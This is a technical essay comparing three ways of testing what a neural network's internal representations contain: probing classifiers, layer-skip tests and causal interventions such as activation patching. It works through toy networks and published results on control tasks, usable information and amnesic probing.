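# Probes, skip tests and causal interventions: three measures of what a neural network's internal representations contain

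## What do the three tests measure, and how can they disagree?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights. Instead of setting the weights by hand, engineers choose a training procedure that adjusts them until the network does well on examples. People can inspect every arithmetic step in the trained network, but this doesn't directly show them what each step is for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field with a focus on AI safety. The hope is that understanding a model's insides will help people predict and control behaviour that tests of its answers would miss.

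Much of the evidence about what a network's internal representations contain comes from three kinds of experiment. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the numbers inside the network. In a skip test, a researcher runs the network with one of its parts left out and checks whether it still does its task. In a causal intervention, the researcher overwrites some of the internal numbers during a run and compares the output with what it was before. Write-ups of all three tend to conclude that a layer "represents" something or "matters" for something, which causes confusion because the tests measure different things. Probes measure what someone can read from a layer, skip tests measure what the network can do without, and causal interventions measure what changes its output. One layer can do well on any of these tests and badly on the others.

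### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The list a layer produces for a given input to the network is called an activation. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a separate activation for each token's position.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and transformers have a feature that makes all three tests easy to run. A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

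h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector that enters layer l, a(l) is what attention adds and m(l) is what the MLP adds. The running sum h is the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the encoding of the input tokens plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a matrix turns h into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

So whatever layer 3 writes stays in the stream at layer 30, unless something in between writes the opposite. And because every layer only adds a term, an experimenter can delete a term and still have a vector of the right shape to pass on. (Layers read a rescaled copy of the stream, which makes the bookkeeping slightly inexact. Barez and colleagues treat the rescaling as a factor that reweights the terms.)

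Each term in the sum is a function of the stream below it, though, so the terms are less independent than they look. Deleting the term from layer 5 also changes the terms from layers 6, 7 and 8, since those layers now receive a different input. Most of the disagreements between the three tests come from this dependence.

### Training a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what individual layers contribute. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure formally. The researcher takes a network already trained on some task, freezes its weights, and picks a property z that may or may not be related to that task. In Belinkov's example, the network classifies text as positive or negative, and z is the part of speech of each word. The researcher then runs inputs with known values of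 z through the frozen network, stores the activations at one layer, and trains a new classifier, the probe, to predict z from those activations. The probe's score is its accuracy on examples it was not trained on.

A linear probe for a binary property computes w·h + c, a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, and predicts one value if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. More elaborate probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network. Belinkov points out that the score depends on the probe, the probe's dataset, the network and the network's training data, so "the layer encodes z" is shorthand for a claim about all four. A property is readable at a layer if a stated family of probes predicts it better than suitable controls, such as the same probes trained on scrambled labels.

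The researcher trains the network once, then trains the probe on stored vectors. This second step does not involve the network's output or original task. A probe can therefore score perfectly even if no later layer uses z.

### Skipping a layer

A skip test needs no new classifier. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, describe the operation in one line. To skip layer s, run the prompt as usual up to that point, set

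h(s+1) := h(s)

and let the rest of the network carry on. Layer s+1 receives exactly what layer s received. In terms of the running sum, the researcher has put zero in place of a(s) + m(s), and every later layer computes its own term afresh on the altered stream. Nobody retrains anything. The researcher then scores the network on its task with and without the layer, and if the score hardly falls, the network can do without that layer on that task. The same goes for smaller parts, such as a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer).

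A skip test is a causal intervention in the broad sense, because it sets an activation to a chosen value during a run. Csordás and colleagues call it one. Besides the task score, they record the fraction by which each later layer's contribution changes when an earlier layer is skipped, to find out which layers build on which. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a whole range of methods as a single operation, setting a variable to a value. Under this description, zeros, noise, a projection of the original vector and a value from another input are different choices of value.

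The skip test still deserves its own name because it removes everything the layer would have written at every position and measures only overall performance. If accuracy falls by ten points, the layer did something the task needed, but researchers can't tell what from the drop alone. A narrower intervention can change one fact, and researchers can predict which way the output should move.

### Setting an activation to a chosen value

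*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the narrower kind of intervention with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". To find where the model represents the landmark, a researcher runs a second prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves its activations. They then rerun the Colosseum prompt, but replace the activation at one place, such as the MLP output of layer 10, with the one saved from the Louvre run. The rest of the model computes as normal. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the saved activation carried information about the landmark that the model went on to use. Repeating this for every layer gives a map of where the model carries that information.

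Patching replaces an activation with the one that the network computed on a different, chosen input. The choice of that input determines what the patch tests. An activation in the middle of the Colosseum prompt carries many facts at once (the text is in English, it is about a place, the place is the Colosseum), and the Louvre prompt shares all of them except the last. If the patch comes from an Italian version of the sentence instead, the map shows where the model handles language.

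Ablation is a blunter intervention, meant to remove a signal. There are three common kinds: zero ablation replaces an activation with zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over some body of text, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on some other input. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally do not regard zero ablation as principled unless zero is the unit's normal resting value. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer mean ablation for much the same reason, since there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a typical activation. The skip h(s+1) := h(s) is zero ablation applied to everything a layer adds.

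For any of these, the size of the effect is the difference in output between two runs. Barez and colleagues write it as M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced)), where f is the network, S is the component being studied and M is a number calculated from the output, such as the gap between the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".

An effect that matches a prediction is more convincing than one that is merely large, because damaging enough of a network will change its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we guess that it stores the sum of the first two at a particular location. We run it on (1, 2, 3), where it should answer 6, and overwrite that location with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the guess is right, the location now holds 9 instead of 3, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. An answer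 of 7 or 40 would also be an effect, but it would count against the guess. By this standard, a network uses a represented property if changing that property, and not something else, changes the output in the way we would predict from the property.

### Necessity, sufficiency, total effect and direct effect

Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, and Heimersheim and Nanda think people underrate how much the direction of copying matters. The method uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows some behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. In "noising", an activation from the corrupted run is copied into the clean one, and if the behaviour breaks, the activation was necessary to maintain it. "Denoising" copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

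Noising can identify a component that denoising misses, and vice versa. Suppose a model needs correct signals from both P and Q to produce the right answer. Corrupting either one breaks the answer, so noising identifies both. Denoising P alone restores nothing because Q is still corrupted, and the same is true of denoising Q alone. Now suppose either signal is enough. Denoising either one restores the answer, so denoising identifies both, but noising them one at a time identifies neither because the other signal is still correct.

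*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) contains a proof that patching and ablation can also disagree outside logic gates. In its idealised model, one quantity determines whether a patch flips a decision and another determines whether an ablation does, and neither quantity limits the other. For example, a decision might depend on the sign of a score of −1, made up of two contributions of −½. Ablating either contribution leaves a score of −½, so the decision stands. Patching one of them with a value of +1 from another input raises the score to +½, which flips the decision.

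*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examines the common inference from "patching S changed the behaviour" to "S is the mechanism". A successful patch shows that intervening on S is enough to shift the output on average. Other components might shift it just as well, and the patch doesn't show that the output would have been different without S. That last claim is about a particular input, and testing it requires specifying what stays fixed when S is removed.

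*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines, for neural networks, the two standard choices of what to hold fixed when a researcher changes an activation. Let Y be the output and Z the activation that the researcher changes from its original value z to a new value z′.

- The total effect is the change in Y when Z becomes z′ and everything downstream is free to react.
- The direct effect is the change in Y when Z becomes z′ and all other components stay at the values they had in the original run.

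The distinction comes from mediation analysis, a branch of causal statistics, and Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought it to language models in a study of which neurons and attention heads carry gender bias. Ordinary patching and ablation measure total effects. For a direct effect the experimenter has to hold the other components in place by hand, or else use the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate vector and, applied to one layer's output, closely approximates that layer's direct effect. (Terminology varies: Mueller calls the change after an ordinary patch the indirect effect.)

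The total effect of removing a useful part can be smaller than the direct effect, and in the first network below it is zero. One might expect it to be at least as large, since the removal can also disrupt later parts.

### A used component and an idle copy

The network's only task is to report a label y, which is +1 or −1 equally often. The label could represent whether a film review is favourable. Three components each write one number into their own slot in the residual stream.

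- A works out the label from the input and writes a = y.
- R also works out the label and writes r = y, but nothing reads R's slot.
- B comes after A, receives both the input and a, and writes the difference b = y − a.

The answer is the sign of a + b. If the sum is zero, the network tosses a coin.

In an ordinary run, a equals y, so b is 0, the sum is y, and the answer is always right. Both halves of the design have precedents. In an appendix, Geiger and colleagues build a small adding network in which two of three hidden units hold a partial result perfectly but have an output weight of zero, which is R's situation. McGrath and colleagues use a toy model with a second term that is zero while the first is intact and supplies the missing value when the first is gone, which is close to B's situation.

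The slots of A and R both hold the label, so a linear probe scores 100% on each. The slot of B holds 0 for every input, so a probe there scores 50%, which is chance.

In the skip tests, skipping R changes nothing because nothing reads it. Skipping B leaves the sum at a + 0 = y. If A is skipped, the slot a holds 0, so B writes y − 0 = y and the sum is still y. Accuracy is 100% in all three cases. It falls to 50% only when the experimenter skips A and B together, which makes the sum zero.

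For the interventions, we run an input with y = +1 but replace a with −1, its value on an input with the opposite label. B now computes +1 − (−1) = 2, so the sum is −1 + 2 = +1 and the answer does not change. If we also hold b at 0, its value in the original run, the sum is −1 and the answer flips, as it does for every input. Swapping r changes nothing, whether or not we hold b. Swapping b also changes nothing, because b is 0 on both inputs.

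| Test | A | R | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Task accuracy with the component skipped | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers flipped by a swap, everything downstream free (total effect) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers flipped by a swap, other components held (direct effect) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In an ordinary run the answer is y + 0, and the y comes from A. Removing R from the design would not affect any run, disturbed or not. But A and R have the same entries in the first three rows, so someone with only a probe and a skip test could not tell them apart, and would probably describe both as storing a label that the network does not need.

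Real models contain cases similar to R. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which internal features feed a probe and which feed the model's output in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Ablating the features that fed only the probe flipped none of the model's top predictions. Ablating those that fed only the output flipped all of them and left the probe's score about the same. The second group was on average nearly twice as large as the first, which may partly explain the 100% result, so the 0% result is more informative.

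The result in the third row does not depend on the choice of swap. If we write any number v into a, B responds with y − v and the sum is v + y − v = y, so changing a alone never affects the answer. The Stanford AI Lab post suggests that if interventions on a hidden state never affect a network's behaviour, the state plays no causal role. That rule is safe for the network in the post, because its single hidden layer feeds straight into the output and no later component can make up for a change. But if we applied the rule here, with everything downstream free to react, we would conclude that neither A nor R plays a causal role.

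A is hidden by compensation, a change in downstream components that offsets part of the damage. In this example it offsets all of the damage, because the swap has a direct effect of −2y on the sum and B adds +2y, for a total of zero. In real networks compensation is usually partial (McGrath and colleagues put it at around 70% in the middle layers of one language model), so a used component tends to look weaker than it is but seldom appears to have no effect.

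An example that Mueller credits to the philosopher Ned Hall fits this network well. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and lives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have lived anyway. In the network, the altered value of a corresponds to the boulder, B's response to the ducking, and the right answer to survival. Each step depends on the one before it, but the right answer does not depend on the altered value of a. Mueller argues more broadly that researchers who test one component at a time will systematically miss causes of this kind, where a second cause would be enough by itself.

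A is not necessary for the right answer, since the network manages without it. Whether A is sufficient depends on which of two procedures from Barez and colleagues the experimenter uses. In the first, the experimenter keeps A intact, overwrites everything outside it with values from a corrupted run, and checks whether the behaviour survives. In this network b is 0 in the corrupted run too, so the sum is a = y and A passes every time. In the second, the experimenter starts from the corrupted run, where the input has label −y, and patches in the clean value a = y. B then receives the corrupted input and writes −y − y = −2y, so the sum is −y and A fails every time. The results differ because B can react to the patched value in the second procedure but is overwritten in the first. On a network without B, the two procedures would agree.

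The network also differs from a simple OR gate, where denoising one signal restores the answer. In the network, B works from the input it has and corrects the output towards that input's label, so patching in either direction has no effect on the answer.

It seems fair to call A used, even though changing a alone never alters the answer in a free run. The earlier definition requires a change in the property "and not something else", but the free swap changes both a and b. When b is held fixed, only a changes, and the output changes exactly as expected from the label. There is still a reasonable case against calling A used, because if the term is supposed to help someone decide what to cut from a network or where to edit it, A is no more useful than R.

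Even so, use should not be defined as the direct effect. Suppose the network had a different final stage, in which a component C copied a and the answer came from C's slot alone. The answer would then depend entirely on A, but the direct effect of a would be zero, because holding C in place blocks the only route to the output. McGrath and colleagues note more generally that components at the end of a circuit have large direct effects, while those inside it act through others. An experimenter who does not know the wiring needs both swaps, because in the chain with C the free swap detects A and the held swap misses it, while the reverse is true with B.

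B is the hardest of the three to find. A probe recovers nothing from it, and neither skipping it nor swapping it between inputs has any effect. Yet the network still works without A only because of B. Skipping A and B together would expose it, and so would training a fresh probe on B's slot during runs in which A is missing, where b equals y and the probe scores 100%. Neither test is routine on a large model. An 80-layer model has 3,160 pairs of layers to skip, and a real backup may well consist of more than one layer.

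### A label that no linear probe can separate

In the second network the tests disagree the other way round: the probe fails and the network depends on the activation completely. A single component writes a vector with two entries, h = (s, s·y). Here y is the label as before, and s is a random sign, +1 or −1, drawn afresh for every input. The output is the product of the two entries. Since s·s is always 1, the product is s·s·y = y, and the network is always right. There are only four possible activations:

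| s | y | h | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (+1, +1) | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | (+1, −1) | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, +1) | −1 |

These points are the corners of a square, with equal labels at opposite corners. No straight line separates the two positive corners from the two negative ones. A linear probe's score at the midpoint of two points is the average of its scores at those points. A probe that classified all four corners correctly would therefore have a positive score at the midpoint of the positive pair and a negative score at the midpoint of the negative pair. This is impossible, because both midpoints are (0, 0).

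A linear probe can reach at most 75% accuracy, by drawing a line that separates one corner from the other three. Linear probes are usually fitted by logistic regression, which reaches only 50% when the four cases are equally common, because each entry of h is then uncorrelated with the label and the best fit sets all the weights to zero.

If we intervene by replacing h with zeros, which here is the same as replacing it with its mean, the product becomes 0. The network then guesses at random, and accuracy drops to 50%. Skipping the component that writes h has the same result. If we instead replace h with its value from any input with the opposite label, the product becomes −y, whatever that input's sign s, so every answer flips. Nothing else lies between h and the output, so the total and direct effects are equal and no compensation can obscure them. By the standard we applied to the adding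 network, h carries the label and the network uses it.

Someone who ran only the linear probe would have reported that the label is absent from this layer, but a probe that can multiply the two entries scores 100%. The claim therefore has to specify the family of probes. No probe of any family can recover the label from one entry alone, because s and s·y each take their two values with equal probability whatever the label is.

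The intervention can mislead in the same way if the experimenter picks too small a unit. Suppose the experimenter replaces only the second entry of h with that of a random opposite-label input. The product becomes −y if the two inputs share the same s and stays y if they don't, so half of the answers flip. Half also flip when the donor input has the *same* label, because its sign s differs from the original input's half the time. The first result is therefore not evidence of a moderate effect of the label, although it looks like one on its own. Swapping the whole vector passes this check, because every answer stays the same with a same-label donor and flips with an opposite-label donor.

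## What does a probe's score say about a layer?

Probe accuracy often rises with depth, and at first sight information theory seems to forbid this. The mutual information between an activation R and a label Y is

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the label, or the average uncertainty about it in bits, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A theorem called the data-processing inequality applies to any chain in which each step depends only on the step before, as the layers of a network do. No later step in such a chain can have more mutual information with the label than an earlier one, so a layer can preserve or lose information about the label but cannot add any.

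Alain and Bengio discussed this puzzle in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, to name the object in a photograph. The probes' error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block of layers, 57% after the twelfth and 31% after the sixteenth. Part of this improvement may come from the later probes having more numbers to work with. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel into one number, which gave the probes 256 numbers in the first block and 2,048 in the last. But the probes' error also fell steadily in a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

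They answer that a network rearranges information into a form that a simple classifier can use. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of a file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but a person deciding whether to run away could use only the photograph.

### Usable information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that probing should estimate the mutual information between a representation R and a label Y. A probe assigns a probability to each possible label, and its loss is −log of the probability it gave the right label. The average loss is never below H(Y | R), so H(Y) minus the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should always use the best probe they can find, however complicated.

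The same view implies that the activations of a language model such as BERT contain exactly as much information about any property of a sentence as the sentence itself does. This holds if no two sentences produce identical activations, which is almost certain. Someone who wanted only the mutual information could therefore skip the network and train a classifier on the text. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this, suggested that probing might not be well grounded, and called for a formal definition of how easy a property is to extract.

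Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just published a suitable definition. They begin by fixing a family V of functions, such as all linear probes, each of which turns an activation into probabilities for the label. Then

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log f[R](Y) over all f in V

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss that members of V can reach without seeing R. The difference is the usable information, or V-information. If V contains every possible function, it equals the mutual information. The family must also include functions that ignore R (for a linear probe, those with all weights at zero), so seeing R can never make the best prediction worse.

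Computation can increase usable information. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, but an ordinary text classifier can predict the topic only from the plain text, so decryption increases the information that the classifier can use. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that there is no violation, because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. The two papers differ only in wording, since the inequality concerns mutual information, which decryption leaves unchanged.

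In a small example, the two quantities move in opposite directions. The activation is again h = (s, s·y), where y is a label of +1 or −1 and s is a random sign. If the next layer has a single unit, u = max(0, s + s·y), it outputs 2 when both entries of h are +1, which happens for a quarter of inputs, and 0 otherwise. The label must be +1 when u is 2, but when u is 0 the label is +1 in one case out of three, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is ¾ × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, so u has 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 bits of information about the label. If the layer also has a second unit, v = max(0, −s − s·y), which outputs 2 when both entries are −1, then u + v is 2 whenever y is +1 and 0 whenever y is −1.

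| Activation | Mutual information with y | Usable by linear probes | Accuracy of logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = (s, s·y) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |
| u alone | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits | 75% |
| u and v | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |

Between h and u, the network throws away more than two thirds of the information about the label, and the probe's accuracy goes up.

In language models, a probe's score can also rise from layer to layer because attention moves information between positions. The inequality applies to all positions of a layer together, but a probe usually reads the vector at one position. Pimentel and colleagues give the example of "love", which is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". A vector that identifies only the word does not determine its role, but a later vector at the same position can, once attention has added information about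 the neighbouring words. A rise in the score may therefore mean that information has arrived at that position, that it has become easier to extract, or both.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) draws the opposite conclusion to Pimentel and colleagues. It argues that if mutual information makes the network irrelevant, probing must measure something else. A function that gives every sentence its own serial number preserves all the mutual information, although nobody would call the serial number a useful representation of the sentence. I find this convincing. The drawback is that every result now depends on the choice of the family V, and researchers don't agree on the right one. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't recommend one.

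### Control tasks with random labels

Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech with 97% accuracy. The network may have computed the part of speech, or the layer may only identify the word, with the probe learning from its training examples which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising words. In their control task, they gave each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar can't predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

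They tested ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers that take context into account, and an untrained network of a similar kind:

| Layer | Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1 | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 1 | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
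| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The large MLP scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe, but it can also learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its score is weaker evidence about the layer. Cutting it to ten hidden units barely lowers its accuracy and makes it much more selective. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

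Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Probes on layer 1 of ELMo predict parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on layer 2, but the layer 2 probes are more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, so probes there benefit more from it. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

Control tasks also have a weakness. The random tags carry no grammar, but they depend entirely on the word, so a layer that identifies words clearly makes the task easier for any probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it would have ranked worst in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested otherwise. Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as inconclusive, which seems right.

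The random labels also have to match the shortcut a researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for instance, randomises its control labels by position in a chain of reasoning, because position alone predicts part of the outcome.

### Untrained networks

A high score may also have nothing to do with training. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing for similar false findings in neural networks by running the whole analysis on networks with random weights to see whether it still finds something.

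The proposed test trains the same kind of probe on B randomised copies of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough for p to fall below 0.05, so the check is practical even for fairly large models.

The paper tries this on three probing tasks. For sentiment in film reviews, linear probes on every layer of BERT beat chance by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies. The sentiment result shows that beating chance is a very weak standard. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because the experiment used only 1,000 sentences, which may be too few to detect a modest difference, and the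 advantage over random copies grew in the later layers.

Random layers do so well because they scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them. If "terrible" predicts a bad review, a trace of "terrible" in the activations predicts it too. Random layers can even make a property *easier* to read, so probe accuracy can rise from layer to layer in an untrained network. Alain and Bengio found that, before any training, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of the digit-recognising network. Most of the fall came at the first nonlinear step, much as the units u and v made the label readable above.

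The paper's third task is to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the random copies keep the trained input embeddings (the vectors that the model looks up for each token before its first layer) and randomise only the later layers. A probe on the embeddings alone accounts for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After a pass through the random layers, the figure falls to about 38%. Probes on the trained layers do slightly better than probes on the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference is well beyond chance. The trained layers therefore add some information about location, but much of it is already in the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested a different claim, about everything the model had learned.

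Comparing a trained layer with an untrained network on accuracy alone can understate what training added. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, layer 2 of ELMo beat the untrained network by only 0.3 points in accuracy but by 10.8 points in selectivity. They conclude that probes on the untrained network mostly used word identity, while probes on layer 2 had to rely more on something the network had learned.

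### Conditional probing

A common way to discount what the words give away is to probe the input embeddings too and subtract:

baselined performance = Perf(R) − Perf(B)

where R is the layer's activation, B is the embedding, and Perf is the probe's score. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt gives an example of how this can go wrong. A four-word sentence uses "record" both as a noun and as a verb. A probe on the embeddings gives each word its most common tag, and gets three out of four right. Now imagine a layer that encodes the part of speech only where it differs from the word's most common one, and contains zeros everywhere else. A probe on that layer scores 25%, so its baselined performance is −50 points. Yet the layer encodes exactly the case that requires an understanding of the sentence.

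Conditional probing gives the probe both vectors at once:

conditional performance = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

The brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end, and the zeros keep the input the same length. In the example, the probe with both vectors gets all four words right, so the conditional performance is 100 − 75 = 25 points. The layer no longer loses credit for failing to repeat what the embeddings already provide. If Perf is the negative of the average loss, this estimates the usable information that R adds to B:

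I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

Conditioning on the embeddings can change the shape of a layerwise curve. Hewitt and colleagues probed RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT. With simple subtraction, part-of-speech information appeared to decay in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the embeddings decayed, while the part that depended on context stayed readable much deeper into the network. In ELMo, conditioning shrank the gap between the two layers from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Conditioning did not change the trend in RoBERTa for sentiment or for the names of people and places.

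### Layerwise curves in newer models

Most of these methods come from work on ELMo and BERT, so Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, checked whether the patterns hold more widely. They probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. At every layer they trained a linear probe and a small MLP to predict a word's lexeme, which is the same for "walk" and "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense, which is the same for "walked" and "jumped".

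Probes could read inflection almost everywhere. In English, linear probes stayed at around 90–100% accuracy through all the layers, with selectivity of 40–60 percentage points. Accuracy on the lexeme started at 80–100% and fell with depth, most steeply in Turkish, from 95% to 25%. Accuracy in Russian and Chinese was still 60–80% in the later layers. Selectivity for the lexeme was close to zero at every depth.

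Li and Subramani read this near-zero selectivity as a sign that the early accuracy comes from surface correlations, but I think it shows less than that. To predict a lexeme, a probe mostly has to recognise a word form and recall its dictionary entry. The control task also requires it to recognise a word form and recall a label, so we should expect similar scores even if the layer identifies words perfectly. Li and Subramani also caution that the lexeme task has far more possible answers than the inflection task, and that rare words account for most of the errors, so part of the contrast may come from the lexeme task's greater difficulty.

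The MLP probes were slightly more accurate than the linear ones at most depths but less selective, which agrees with the ELMo results. Li and Subramani argue that lexeme accuracy falls with depth because the lexeme is encoded increasingly nonlinearly. But if the encoding in later layers were only mildly nonlinear, the MLP should have recovered most of the lost accuracy, and it recovered only a little. The encoding may be too complicated for 64 hidden units to decode, or less of the information may remain at that word's position. These probes cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

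Properties of a text are often easier to extract from a language model's intermediate layers than from its last. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used activations from different layers as features for 32 text-embedding tasks, and found that intermediate layers consistently gave better results than the last across different architectures. The contrast with ResNet-50 is not surprising, because Alain and Bengio probed for the same classes that ResNet-50 had learned to predict, and its last layer has to make those classes easy for a linear classifier to separate. A language model's last layer has to make the next token easy to predict, which doesn't require preserving other properties of the text.

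### Interpreting high scores, low scores and rising curves

A good score on new examples shows that this family of probes can extract the property from this layer, on data like the test data. Hewitt describes a successful probe as a constructive proof of a lower bound on how extractable the property is, because a better probe may extract more but cannot lower that bound. To credit the result to the network's training, a researcher also has to show that probes score lower on untrained copies of the network. To claim that the layers add something to the input embeddings, the researcher needs a conditional performance above zero.

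None of these controls shows that the network uses the property. Hewitt accepts this but argues that readability is still worth measuring, because people build other systems on top of a network's middle layers and want to know what is easy to extract from them. That is a good reason to train probes, but it doesn't help explain the network's own answers. Researchers have tried to test whether the network uses the property by deleting the direction that a probe reads.

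A low score supports only the claim that this family of probes, with this much training data, failed to extract the property. The claim becomes stronger if larger probes with more data also fail, but it still doesn't establish that the information is absent. A whole layer of a language model nearly always contains the information, because distinct sentences almost certainly produce distinct activations. Information can be missing at a single position, but a failed probe does not prove that it is.

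When a curve rises between two layers, the property has become easier for that family of probes to extract. A researcher should draw the same curve for an untrained copy of the network before attributing the rise to anything the network learned. Even if only the trained network's curve rises, the rise doesn't show where the network computes the property. If the score peaks at layer 15, the network may have computed the property at another position several layers earlier and then moved it to the position the probe reads.

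## Does deleting what a probe reads show whether the network used it?

A linear probe picks out a direction in the space of activations. A researcher who wants to know whether the network uses what the probe reads can delete that direction and see what happens. The usual procedure scales the probe's weights to a vector w of length 1 and replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h·w)w

Here h·w is how far h extends along w. Subtracting that much of w from h leaves h′, which has no component along w, so the probe gives the same answer for every input. The researcher then runs the rest of the network on h′ and measures how well the network does its task. People tend to read a large drop in performance as evidence that the network used the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it didn't.

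Both readings assume that the deletion removed the property and little else. But a different probe may still be able to read the property afterward, and the deletion can also remove information that the network needs for other reasons.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) set out the reasoning behind this kind of test. If a network uses a property for some task, it should get worse at the task when the property is gone. They did not stop at one direction, though. They used iterative nullspace projection, a method from *Null It Out* by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), which works as follows:

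1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete every direction that the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and delete its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

A probe's nullspace is the set of vectors for which all the probe's weighted sums are zero, and each deletion moves the activations into it. The deletion has to be repeated because several directions can each carry part of the same information. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy, because the method only removes information that linear probes can read.

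Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of BERT, whose task is to name the word at each position. They deleted six grammatical properties, one at a time, and compared the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. The words were visible in the input, which made the task easy, and BERT named 94% of them correctly before any deletion.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Words right after deletion | Words right after random deletion |
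|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
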